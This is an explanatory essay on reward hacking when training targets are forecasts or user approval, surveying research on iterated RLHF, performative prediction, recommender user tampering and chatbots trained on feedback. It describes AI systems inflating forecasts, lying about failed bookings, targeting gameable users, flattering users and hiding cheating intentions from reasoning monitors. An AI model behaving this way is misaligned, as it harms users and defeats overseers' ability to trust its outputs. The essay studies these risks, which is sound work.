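Experiments with language models suggest that retraining helps substantially but doesn't end the problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model, used as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, selected the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy on these choices and optimised a policy against it. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy usually had 70 million, and the policy had 410 million.

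Strong optimisation pushed the gold reward below zero in the first round but not in the fourth, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training the proxy on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four under every design.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked much worse. That policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the last two rounds. A company that has trained an agent against a flawed forecaster for a year should therefore probably go back to an earlier version of the agent after retraining the forecaster. Wolf and colleagues used small models and immediate labels, so they didn't test what happens when each correction arrives a year late.

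Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout training, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

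A second language model had identified 20 such habits. Baldo and colleagues used them to build about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the better answer was a high-scoring reply with none of these habits, and the worse answer had at least one. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so examples. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the habits were mostly different this time. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test data (78.48% and 78.61%), so their test accuracy didn't indicate how well either would work when a policy was trained against it.

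This is a weaker test than retraining on real outcomes. The old reward model helped choose the better answers, so its errors could carry over. No psychologist judged the new pairs, and there was only one round.

Retraining can also make gaming harder to find. In a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. They cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor part of training, models learned to keep their intentions out of that reasoning and went on cheating.

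The reward models in Wolf and Baldo's experiments received the whole answer they were scoring, so the policy had no hidden actions, but overoptimisation persisted. The renewal forecaster receives only what is logged by the end of the first day, which leaves more room for the kind of inflation Stein described.

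## Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict

So far, only the training algorithm has received the renewal forecasts. A company would probably also show them to its staff, who could use them to decide which customers to help. The forecast would then affect whether a customer renews. This gives the agent another incentive to inflate forecasts and can give the forecaster an incentive to report something other than its actual estimate.

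### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

A bank that thinks an applicant may default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions that change their own outcomes *performative* and gives a mathematical framework for them.

Let θ stand for the forecaster's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of cases, including their outcomes, that results when people act on that forecaster's predictions. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures the forecaster's error on a case *z*. Its *performative risk* is

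PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, a forecaster's parameters θ affect only its loss on each case. When forecasts change outcomes, θ also affects the cases themselves, so a forecaster can reduce its performative risk (its average loss on the data it helps produce) by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. A forecaster is *performatively optimal* if no other forecaster has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other forecaster has a lower average loss on the data that the first one helped produce. Retraining a stable forecaster on that data therefore leaves it unchanged.

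Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. A visible feature *X* is either +1 or −1, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θ*X*, and the real probability is 1/2 + μ*X* + εθ*X*. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε determines how far the real probability moves towards the forecast. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

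Suppose μ is 0.1, ε is 0.3 and *X* is +1. The stable forecaster predicts heads with a probability of 64.3%, which is right. The optimal one predicts 75%, although the real probability is 67.5%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230), because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

Retraining can find the stable forecaster, but only if the feedback is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues' condition is

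ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the forecaster. Moving the parameters by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most ε, measured by how far the cases must shift on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the parameters or data change. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. For a single forecast with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that moving the forecast by one point moves the average outcome by less than one point.

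If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. A stable point need not be the optimum, but if the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

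### Retraining when the feedback is strong

On a large platform, the forecast may affect the outcome more than anything else. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still work in a limited sense. Its example is a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time.

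Suppose the average outcome is *s* + *kf*, where *f* is the forecast. The *stable signal* *s* is the part that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as the effect of the video's quality, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining minimises the squared error plus a penalty of δ*f*². Without the penalty, the best new forecast would be the average outcome under the old forecast. The penalty shrinks it:

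*f*(new) = (*s* + *k* × *f*(old)) / (1 + δ).

Setting the new forecast equal to the old one gives the fixed point

*f* = *s* / (1 + δ − *k*).

Each round multiplies the distance to this point by *k*/(1 + δ), so retraining converges only if *k* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

With a signal of 1, feedback of 0.5 and no penalty, forecasts that start at 0 rise to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. This stable forecast is twice the signal, and it is accurate because the outcome is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Half of that outcome comes from the forecast itself.

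If the feedback is 1.5, the forecasts go to 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and keep growing. A penalty with δ = 1 stops this growth, and the forecasts settle at 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2. Developers usually add such penalties, known as *regularisation*, so that a model doesn't fit noise in its data. Here the penalty controls the feedback loop but makes the forecast wrong, because a forecast of 2 leads to an outcome of 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

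The ranking remains correct if the feedback is equally strong for every video, because each forecast is then the same multiple of its signal and the best video still has the highest forecast. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. A correct ranking is useful to a platform that only has to put videos in order, but less useful to a company that uses the forecast itself as an agent's reward or needs to know how many customers will renew.

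Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback varies between videos. By Hardt's formula, a video with a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.5 has a stable forecast of 2, while a better video with a signal of 1.2 and feedback of 0.2 has a stable forecast of 1.5.

Hardt also gives a shortcut. In the sequence 0, 1, 1.5, the second change is half the first, so *k* must be 0.5, and the developer can calculate the signal and the stable forecast without waiting for more rounds. With renewals, where each round takes a year, this could save several years. But the shortcut works only if the signal and the feedback stay the same from round to round.

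### How an inflated forecast partly comes true

Suppose the company's staff give more help to customers with high forecasts because they want to spend their time on accounts they expect to keep. If the chance of renewal is 0.30 + 0.5*f*, where *f* is the forecast, then the stable forecast is 0.30/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60, which is the usual renewal rate.

The agent then sends a customer reminders that make the first day busy, and the forecast rises to 0.72. When only the training algorithm received the forecast, harmless reminders left the renewal rate at 60%. Now the staff see 0.72 and give the customer more help, which raises the chance of renewal to 66%, halfway between the original rate and the inflated forecast.

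An audit that compares forecasts with recorded renewals will find a gap of 6 points instead of 12. The company would need about 450 of these accounts, instead of about 120, to detect it by the same statistical standards as before. An experiment with reminders would be even more misleading, because it would correctly find that they cause renewals. The reminders now count as improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition, although the software is no more useful and the agent only gave the staff a false impression.

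Companies often do the opposite and help the customers they expect to lose. If a forecast of *f* makes the chance of renewal 0.90 − 0.5*f*, the stable forecast is again 0.60, but inflating it to 0.72 now takes help away from customers and reduces renewals to 54%.

| How staff use the forecast | Renewals at an inflated forecast of 0.72 | Gap an audit would find | Accounts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
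| They don't see it | 60% | 12 points | About 120 |
| More help for high forecasts | 66% | 6 points | About 450 |
| More help for low forecasts | 54% | 18 points | About 50 |

The middle case is the hardest to detect, and it also weakens the mixed design. Because the forecast raises the outcome, the later correction no longer removes all of the gain from manipulating the forecast, and the agent keeps 0.06 on average. An agent trained on observed reward can also gain from manipulating the forecast if the company keeps showing forecasts to its staff. The set-up affects the log, which changes the forecast, and the forecast influences how staff act, which affects the renewal and therefore the reward.

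The company may gain much less than the agent does. If staff hours are limited, extra help for one customer means less for another. If an agent inflated every forecast equally, staff would have no reason to favour anyone, so renewals would stay near 60% and the audit would find most of the 12-point gap. Inflated forecasts come true mainly when only some accounts have them, as in a live test of a new agent against an old one. The new agent could win that test partly by drawing staff time away from the old agent's customers.

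An accuracy audit can't measure how strong the feedback is, because forecasts can be accurate with no feedback or a great deal of it. To measure the feedback, the company has to change the forecasts deliberately. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind for streams of data. The test replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern for a fixed period, then swaps the predictions between groups and checks whether the numbers of similar cases rise or fall with them. In simulations, longer periods made real feedback easier to detect. When there was no feedback, the test falsely detected it in 0% to 20% of runs.

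The software company could show its staff a forecast of 0.50 for one random group of customers and 0.70 for a second random group. If the feedback is 0.5, the groups' renewal rates should differ by 10 points, and detecting that difference would take about 375 accounts per group. The company would wait a year for the result, and during that year its staff would be acting on forecasts that the company knew to be false.

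### Why a proper scoring rule stops working

The forecaster may also gain from changing outcomes. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reports get the best expected score only if the report doesn't affect what happens. Even an honest forecaster gets better scores when the outcome is easier to predict. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that all strictly proper rules favour more extreme distributions in this way, so a forecaster with influence has an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not that benefits anyone.

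When staff help customers with high forecasts, the expected Brier score is 0.30 − 0.10*f*. An honest forecast of 0.60 scores 0.24, while a forecast of 1.00 gets a better (lower) score of 0.20, even though only 80% of those customers renew. A forecaster that optimized only its score would therefore forecast 1.00 for every customer.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with higher stakes. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast *p* of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run becomes

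*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

This formula gives the following results:

| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts of a bank run are accurate once published. Forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same expected Brier score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Forecasting that a run is certain gets the best expected Brier score. Under the log score, which penalizes false certainty without limit, the best forecast is about 97%, although the real chance of a run is then about 94%.

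Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation where the only accurate forecast isn't the best-scoring one. They also prove that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.100.

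A better scoring rule helps only in a narrow case. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rule must give accuracy exponentially more weight at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast poorly where the weight is low. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, in a model of binary forecasts with audits, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in that model.

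Whether a real forecaster has this incentive depends on how it learns. A renewal forecaster trained only on old accounts can't improve its score by changing their outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each retraining treats the latest results as fixed, the forecaster moves towards an accurate forecast under suitable conditions, but it isn't rewarded for choosing one accurate forecast over another. In the bank example, repeated retraining moves a starting forecast of 50% to 10%, and one of 70% to 90%. The forecaster may therefore contribute to a run even though it isn't rewarded for causing one.

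The incentive appears when the company shows a forecast to its staff, waits for the result, and then trains the forecaster to make more forecasts like those that scored well. It could also appear if a capable model understands what determines its scores and tries to improve them.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One solution is to score the forecaster only when its forecast could not have affected the outcome. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, a random *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone. The system receives a reward only in those cases, based on what then happens, so its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows why this removes the incentive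 for self-fulfilling prophecies. Its causal diagram has one copy of the world where people read the answer and another where they don't, and no path leads from the first copy to the reward.

The forecast is honest, but it predicts what happens when staff can't see it. Suppose staff give no extra help to customers whose forecasts are hidden, and 30% of those customers renew. The forecaster will learn to forecast 0.30. When staff see that forecast, they give some help and 45% renew. The company would have to remember that 0.30 is the chance of renewal without that help.

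Users may want a forecast to change the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. Its version of the design moves the erasure events into an imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

Hiding answers has other drawbacks. The company must still record the outcomes of hidden forecasts, and if it hides 5% of 1,000 forecasts, it learns from only 50 accounts. Armstrong and O'Rorke also warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, and that answer could influence the outcome.

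The company could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action the staff might take, such as the chance of renewal with extra help and without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this makes an accurate forecast possible if the forecast affects the outcome only through what the staff do, and nothing else affects both what they do and the outcome.

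A forecaster may report a false probability if doing so improves its score. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and a decision-maker picks the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The decision-maker never tries the better action, so nobody finds out that the forecast was false.

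Boeken and colleagues' most practical solution is to subtract an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty from the score. If the company collects many outcomes for the same forecast and action, it can estimate the squared gap between the forecast and the real renewal rate. In the renewal example, this gap is 0.04 for the forecaster that declares every renewal certain (it forecasts 1.00 and the real rate is 0.80) and zero for the one that forecasts 0.60, so the honest forecaster now scores better. The company still can't tell from this score whether the renewals came from good set-ups or from staff acting on an inflated log.

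### Predicting the next prediction

A forecaster rewarded only for its forecasts of events within a month may not try its best on a forecast for next year. It may instead write whatever looks convincing to the person or model scoring it now. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun on Redwood Research's blog, proposes splitting a long forecast into a chain of short ones.

Arun's example is an election on 7 November. On 7 August, the model predicts the answer it will give on 7 September. On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast, and the developers reward the August answer according to how close it was to the September one. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and that forecast determines the reward for the September answer. The election result determines the reward for the October forecast. If every later version of the model has a reason to be accurate, the best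 strategy in August is to forecast the real result.

The method resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that update an estimate towards a later estimate without waiting for the final result. With no reward before the end and no discount for delay, the rule is

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *a* × (*V*(next) − *V*(now)),

where *V* is the estimate and *a* is the learning rate. If a renewal forecast is 0.72 today and 0.60 next month, and *a* is 0.1, the update moves today's forecast to 0.708. Temporal-difference learning is a way to teach a system to make better estimates. Arun is mainly interested in getting honest answers from a model that can already forecast well, by telling it about the rewards and then keeping the promise.

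Small biases can add up along the chain of forecasts. If the reward is a Brier score and the model adds 0.02 of optimism to each of twelve monthly forecasts, the first will be 0.24 too high. Arun notes that the bias can grow exponentially if the reward is a log score. Training should reduce such biases, because each one causes an error that the developers can see a month later.

The chain doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecaster whether their competitors will remain cautious. It predicts that most will speed up, each company decides that being the only slow one is too risky, and the prediction comes true. Arun adds that the problem may become much harder if the AI system also acts in the world between forecasts.

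The software company might want to use such a chain to reward its agent because it could provide good long-term forecasts with monthly feedback. Arun warns against this use: "Recursive forecasting is pretty fragile to optimization pressure." A policy trained against the forecasts could learn to tamper competently with measurements, making the final result look good when it isn't. The forecaster might also learn to cooperate with later versions of itself to make rewards easier to get, though Arun is unsure how serious that risk is.

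A simpler problem could appear before either of these if the agent sends reminders every month. The log would keep looking good and each inflated forecast would match the next, so the forecaster's measured error would stay near zero for eleven months. The first sign of trouble would be the renewals.

### An agent that learns to move the forecast

Performative prediction describes how a forecast affects the world, but the theory only partly covers the company's design, in which an agent also learns to influence the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues' framework includes strategic classification, but it assumes that the distribution map is fixed, so the same forecaster always produces the same distribution of cases. An agent in training breaks that assumption. An unchanged forecaster will receive ordinary logs from this month's agent and logs full of reminders from next month's.

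Hardt's extension to changing conditions allows the signal and the feedback to vary over time. As long as the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, the effect of the starting point gradually fades with retraining, but there may be no single stable forecast. The shortcut for measuring feedback also stops working, because a change in the forecasts could come from the staff's response or from the agent's new behaviour.

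The theory also judges a forecaster by its errors, but an agent's reward depends on something else, so a stable and accurate forecaster can still reward the reminders. Models of signal jamming cover that problem, but in the versions described earlier, the forecast doesn't change the quality being judged. None of these models includes an agent that learns to inflate a forecast while staff use the same forecast to decide whom to help.

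## Influencing the people whose choices count as the outcome

If the company waits for the actual renewals and keeps its forecasts private, the agent gains nothing by inflating a forecast, but it can still gain by influencing the person who decides whether to renew.

### Different ways to get the same renewal

The agent can change what the customer *believes*, for example by falsely claiming that no other supplier can read the company's files. The customer might still check the claim and learn it's false.

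Changes in what the customer *wants* are harder to undo. Suppose the agent's weekly reports persuade a manager that the most important number in the business is one that only this software calculates. No fact will correct this, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem, because the manager really is satisfied.

*Dependence* can lead a customer to renew without either kind of change. The agent could build 40 reports in a format no other software can open. The customer may then renew because rebuilding the reports would cost more than the contract, even if they know about a better product and want it.

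The agent can also affect which customers remain when the company counts renewals. In the earlier example, half of the customers find the software useful and 80% of them renew, while 40% of the others do. Suppose the agent warns new customers that the software is hard to learn, and half of those who don't find it useful close their accounts within a month. If closed accounts never enter the training data, 750 of 1,000 customers remain and 500 of those renew. Accounts with the warning then renew at a rate of 67%, compared with 60% for accounts without it, so training reinforces the warning even though the company has lost 100 renewals. For recommender systems, Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguished attracting users who are easier to serve from changing the existing ones.

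### A recommender that changes opinions first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that recommend news and political posts. They use the term *user tampering* for a system that manipulates people's opinions through its recommendations to get more engagement later. Their causal diagram contains the path

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward,

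so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

They argue that influencing users differs from tampering with the reward function, because the rule that converts clicks into reward stays intact and the user is part of the world in which the system acts. Several defences against reward tampering therefore don't carry over. These defences assume that the hidden quantity the agent might tamper with doesn't affect what the agent observes next. For a recommender, that quantity is people's opinions, and the system can learn only because those opinions affect clicks.

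Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a Q-learning agent on simulated users. Each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The trained agent spent about the first quarter of the recommendations finding out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly articles from the user's own side. Showing seven right-wing articles to the strongly left-wing user lost the agent about 2.1 clicks (7 × 0.3), but would gain it 5.25 clicks over the last 15 recommendations if it raised the user's click rate to the limit. The agent didn't follow this pattern with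 centrist users, whose opinions it couldn't shift.

A much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. The agent therefore didn't need to polarise users to do well, but repeated training runs still ended with the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the polarisation effect into the simulation, basing it loosely on studies of social media. Their experiment is evidence that an agent can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in real users.

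### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can influence people more directly than recommenders because they write the messages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the process repeated with the updated chatbot.

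| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage users who would approve |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim that the booking worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
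| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The advice environment comes closest to having a delayed outcome, because the user acts on the advice before giving the later ratings. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience in the short term and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for users in general.

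They therefore tested what happens in the therapy environment when only some users are "gameable", meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behaved normally with everyone else. It learned this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

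A simple example shows why training leads the chatbot to target gameable users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises approval by 0.5 among them and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower average approval by 0.48, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.01. The average gain is tiny, but approval rises by 0.5 in each conversation with a gameable user, and the updates from those conversations can teach the chatbot to respond to the cues in them.

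Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language and often found little change after training. With 2% gameable users, the scores were no different from the original chatbot's.

### What the safeguards changed

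Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy environment fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved, so this safeguard could make a developer more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

They also used a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every environment. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and politics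 environments, the filter removed much of the clearly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers let a therapy chatbot reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

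The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to one small model. But the study used simulated users, and its results depend on how the researchers told them to react. The targeting result is the most relevant to real products because it requires only a small minority of people to give feedback in this way.

### Training messages to win customers and voters

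El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded messages that won an audience's choice. Their models wrote product descriptions, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different backgrounds compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news event, and the model learned from the majority's choice. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. These are the results for that version, where an even contest with the untrained model would give a win rate of 50%:

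| Task and model | Win rate | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

GPT-4o judged whether the outputs contained false content, meaning misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. Such content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became more common in both models.

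These increases are less dramatic than the paper's headline figures suggest. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning almost no additional customers, so the false claims may not always have been why a message succeeded.

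El and Zou tested one trained model on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants thought the trained Llama model's product description would make them more likely to buy. Training on simulated choices therefore produced messages that also appealed to people, though nobody in the test had to spend money or use the product.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes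 the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because A/B tests with users went well. Those tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these measures, so the tests were a poor check on training that rewarded the same kind of approval.

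This is good evidence that user approval can be a harmful reward in a real product if other signals don't restrain it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the model had learned to target vulnerable users, the way the chatbots in the therapy experiment did.

### How persuasive current systems are

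The models in these experiments were small, and GPT-4o is now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a person.

In one experiment, elite competitive debaters tried to change people's views on UK policies. They had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about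 21 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems could provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a speaker had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

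This suggests that the people whose choices determine the observed reward may not penalise false claims unless they later discover the truth.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade but didn't train them on the results, so the study measures what an agent could do before any such training. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, typically for about 14 minutes. A busy customer might ignore the agent, but an agent that manages an account for a year would have far more opportunities to persuade.

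### Whose preferences should count

A developer might try to solve the problem by choosing which of the customer's preferences the reward should reflect. If the agent is rewarded for the observed renewal, its reward depends on what the customer wants in month twelve, after a year of the agent's influence. The company could instead base the reward on what the customer wanted on the first day. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight such choices and finds a serious weakness in each.

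In their model, θ stands for a person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what an AI system does. The same event can therefore have a different reward for each θ. To evaluate a sequence of events, the developer has to add up

*R*_θ(event 1) + *R*_θ(event 2) + …

and choose which θ to use for each event.

Their main example is an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want this at first, so the first one has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of these rewards, each judged by Bob's preferences at the time, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step. No policy is best by both his original preferences, which would never favour the influence, and his new ones,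 which favour continuing it.

| Preferences that count | How the choice can fail |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please later |
| Those the person has at the end | The person's earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person had at the start | The system can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI system | The system can't help the person develop beyond that, and can still have reasons to influence them |
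| Those at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at this moment, looking only one step ahead | Quick forms of influence such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the developer considers correct | The developer has to decide which set that is |
| Every set the person could have, acting only if all of them find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

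A system judged by the person's initial preferences gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can keep serving those preferences after they change. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because only his original preferences count.

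Counting the preferences people would have developed on their own requires estimating them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and others modelled users' preferences explicitly and changed the recommender's objective to discourage manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as progress but think researchers still need to better understand how to distinguish natural changes in preferences from induced ones. For example, a user who independently becomes interested in politics should receive more political articles, but a system that relied on the user's old preferences would keep withholding them.

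Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, each of which shows only that an objective can go wrong in some situation, so they don't prove that every objective must fail. They assume that the developer knows exactly what the person wants in every cognitive state. This makes the result stronger, because the conflict remains even with perfect information. They are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles these questions.

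The problem is probably less severe for business software than for a therapist or companion chatbot. Most customers would object to a lie about competitors both before and after hearing it, so the company doesn't need to choose between the customer's earlier and later judgment. But it still needs to find out about the lie, and it can't do that from the renewal record.

### Whether a longer horizon protects people

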